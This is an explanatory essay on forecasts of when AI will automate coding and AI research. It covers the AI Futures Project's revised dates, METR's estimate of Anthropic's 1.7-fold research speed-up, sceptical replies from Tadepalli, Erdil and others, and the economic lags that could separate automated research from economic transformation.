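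All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weak support because he guessed the inputs for all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

A physicist who writes as titotal was much more critical of the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. Titotal thought people should base decisions on a model only if it had strong conceptual reasons behind it or a record of matching real data, and that this one had neither. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never told people to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence.

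Each author adjusts the model's output by judgement. In August, their adjusted dates for the Automated Coder were as follows, assuming development went as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

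The three forecasters' 10% dates for the Automated Coder are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They agree that it could come very soon, and disagree mainly about how long it might take if it doesn't. Lifland made his dates later because the model might have unknown faults and a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and reduced it to 60%.

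### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later, though 2027 is often treated as their expected date. For example, if a forecaster gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

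In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

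The group also makes forecasts by comparing real events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 32, so the takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Later data raised the figure to about 75%, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

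The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. The objection is serious because uplift drives the whole takeoff. One reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. The scenario predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but much weaker evidence that AI speeds up research.

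### The November forecast

The group changed its forecast dates again after METR's November assessment of Anthropic, from which it calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the same speed-up came in about April 2027 in the group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic is roughly five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

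Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 there will be AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. Their methods give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

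| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

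The February date should carry the least weight. The group got it by keeping only the model runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. This treats the 1.7 as certain, although METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. Suppose someone started with the August model's 4% chance that the speed-up was real, and thought METR's findings were ten times as likely if it was real as if it wasn't. They would then put the chance at only about 29%.

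The group concluded instead that its model had been wrong. That is a reasonable response to such a surprise, but it is also a reason to doubt what a filtered version of the same model predicts for 2027. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

The group tried different inputs and changes to the model's structure to find out what went wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. One of the main causes it suspected was how the model handles coding shortly before full automation. The model's forecast had moved three to five years later in December 2025, partly because the model assumed less speed-up at that stage, and METR's result suggests that this assumption was a mistake.

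### How other forecasters have done

Most other forecasters have also underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Specialists did better but still underestimated progress. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

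A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was even further off. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. As Todd points out, AI solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered this unlikely.

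These results are a good reason to distrust late dates for benchmarks and revenue, but they do not support early dates for changes in the economy, because most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

After METR's November assessment, several well-known commentators moved their forecasts earlier. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, extending it leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel, who had given even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

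### If money and researchers run short

The most common argument for a long wait is that the inputs to AI progress cannot keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030. If the largest training run cost $10 billion in 2028 and the cost tripled every year, it would cost $90 billion in 2030, $810 billion in 2032 and over $7 trillion in 2034, which no company could pay. The number of skilled researchers cannot keep growing at its present rate either.

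A slowdown in chips alone would slow AI progress substantially. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from training computation and threefold from better algorithms. If training computation grew only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold. That is about 60% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale, which forecasters usually use to measure progress. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments.

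If this argument is right, transformative AI will probably come either fairly soon or much later. Lifland's August forecast fits this pattern, with a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and the next 40 percentage points spread over four decades. He and Kokotajlo expect growth in training computation and staff to slow. But AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of human researchers, and if the Automated Coder arrives before 2030, limits on spending may take effect too late to delay it.

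Reinforcement learning might also become less productive. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that it teaches a model very little for the computation it uses, because a long attempt may produce only one score. A pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, so an attempt that takes 40 hours of computation provides at most a fortieth of a bit per hour. With task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, the computation needed for each score would grow about tenfold a year, much faster than companies can add chips.

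Developers can reduce this problem by scoring parts of a task separately, or by training on short tasks and relying on the skills to carry over to long ones. METR's measurements have shown no slowdown so far, but Ord's argument is stronger for work like running a café, where it is hard to score each stage separately.

### Tadepalli's case against 2027

The most detailed sceptical reply to the new forecasts is Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli had largely accepted METR's findings at first, but now argues that people have drawn too much from them. METR ruled out training computation as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the chips used for experiments. If that growth had been twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI.

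Tadepalli thinks this kind of growth is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. By the square-root rule, this growth would roughly halve the uplift needed to explain Anthropic's pace. It would also make the acceleration harder to sustain, since a company cannot keep moving chips from other uses into research.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff as much as they report. If extra researchers get in one another's way, so that research output grows only with the square root of their number, then making everyone seven times faster would be worth as much as having 49 times as many people. A company with an AI that did this would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up the AI. He suspects few people at Anthropic would agree to that trade.

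OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, losing 40% of the staff slows work by a factor of about 1.3 (1/√0.6). Tadepalli calculates that a 1.3-fold uplift would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

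OpenAI's question is better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would give up. But it compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out the uplift from GPT-5.2 and earlier models. It also concerns OpenAI rather than Anthropic. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 2, the total would be about 2.6, still well below the 5 that fits the other evidence on Anthropic.

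Tadepalli's evidence from Google is weaker. He argues that if internal AI were decisive, Google DeepMind could not have caught up while its models were worse than its rivals'. But Google's internal models were probably never as far behind as its public ones.

His most important objection concerns the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. Many people who forecast late dates accept that AI may soon take over AI research, but they doubt that this will be enough, because AI might still need data from other kinds of work, and nobody can collect that data quickly. METR's report contains no evidence about this. A Superhuman AI Researcher could reduce the need for data by finding a more efficient way of learning, but the two sides disagree about whether it would do so quickly.

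### Decades instead of years

In 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the best-known case that transformative AI was decades away. He expected AI to produce explosive economic growth eventually, but thought full automation of remote work was about twenty years away. He argued that the computation used to train leading models had grown enormously since the early 2010s but had produced only a few major new abilities, such as playing complex games, using language and reasoning. He thought an AI that could replace any office worker would need several more, including the ability to pursue a plan coherently for months.

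Suppose a billionfold increase in computation produced three such abilities, or one for each thousandfold increase. If companies can afford only one more thousandfold increase, they should get one more ability. After that, progress would depend on growth in chips and the economy, which is slower. Erdil also doubted that software could improve itself quickly without this growth, because research needs experiments and AI learns much of what it needs from real-world use.

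The weakness of this argument is that nobody can count major abilities objectively. Since Erdil made it, the length of tasks that agents can finish on METR's tests has grown from about two hours to a working week over about a year and a half, which is far too short for a thousandfold increase in training computation. But agents still have trouble with shops, cafés and other messy work, which fits his view well. His view would be much less plausible if an agent ran an ordinary business profitably for a year without human help, and more plausible if AI mastered research but still could not run a business that way by 2030. His dates would also be more likely if the missing abilities required a new way of learning.

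### A deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they are earlier than the dates its members actually expect. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if companies go as fast as they can, and there is a 20% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent this. The overall chance is then 48%.

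The early forecasts make a slowdown more likely. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. If enough people agree and act, the forecast dates will be too early even if the technical forecast was correct. Competition makes a pause less likely, since a company that stops alone may let a rival go first.

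### From automated research to a changed economy

Even a correct forecast of when AI research will be automated would not give the date of transformative AI. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the two separately. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

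The definition required two years of progress to match the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up about 1.9 times in April 2024, and METR found a further increase of 1.4 times across all developers since October 2025. Multiplied together, these give about 2.7, so the required acceleration now looks much more likely than either group thought, although it would have to last for two years.

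The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The survey asked how likely extreme events were, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the experts' median estimate was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. The survey had only 18 participants, so the exact figures mean little, but it shows that people can agree about AI research and still expect very different effects on the world.

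The delay depends partly on how much of the economy is physical. Suppose office work and physical work count equally, as labour and computing power do in Cotra's formula. If AI multiplies office work by ten and physical work stays the same, the economy becomes √10, or about 3.2, times larger. If firms take four years to make full use of the AI, this adds about 33% a year to growth, enough to briefly meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI. If they take ten years, it adds only about 12% a year, and growth is about half what she requires.

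The economy could grow 30% a year for longer than that only if machines did the physical work as well. AI could design better robots and factories, and Lifland expects this automation to make the later stages of AI progress faster than the group's model implies. But the first robots would still need human workers and existing factories to build them. A company could therefore have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 even if the economy didn't reach Cotra's growth rate until well into the 2030s.
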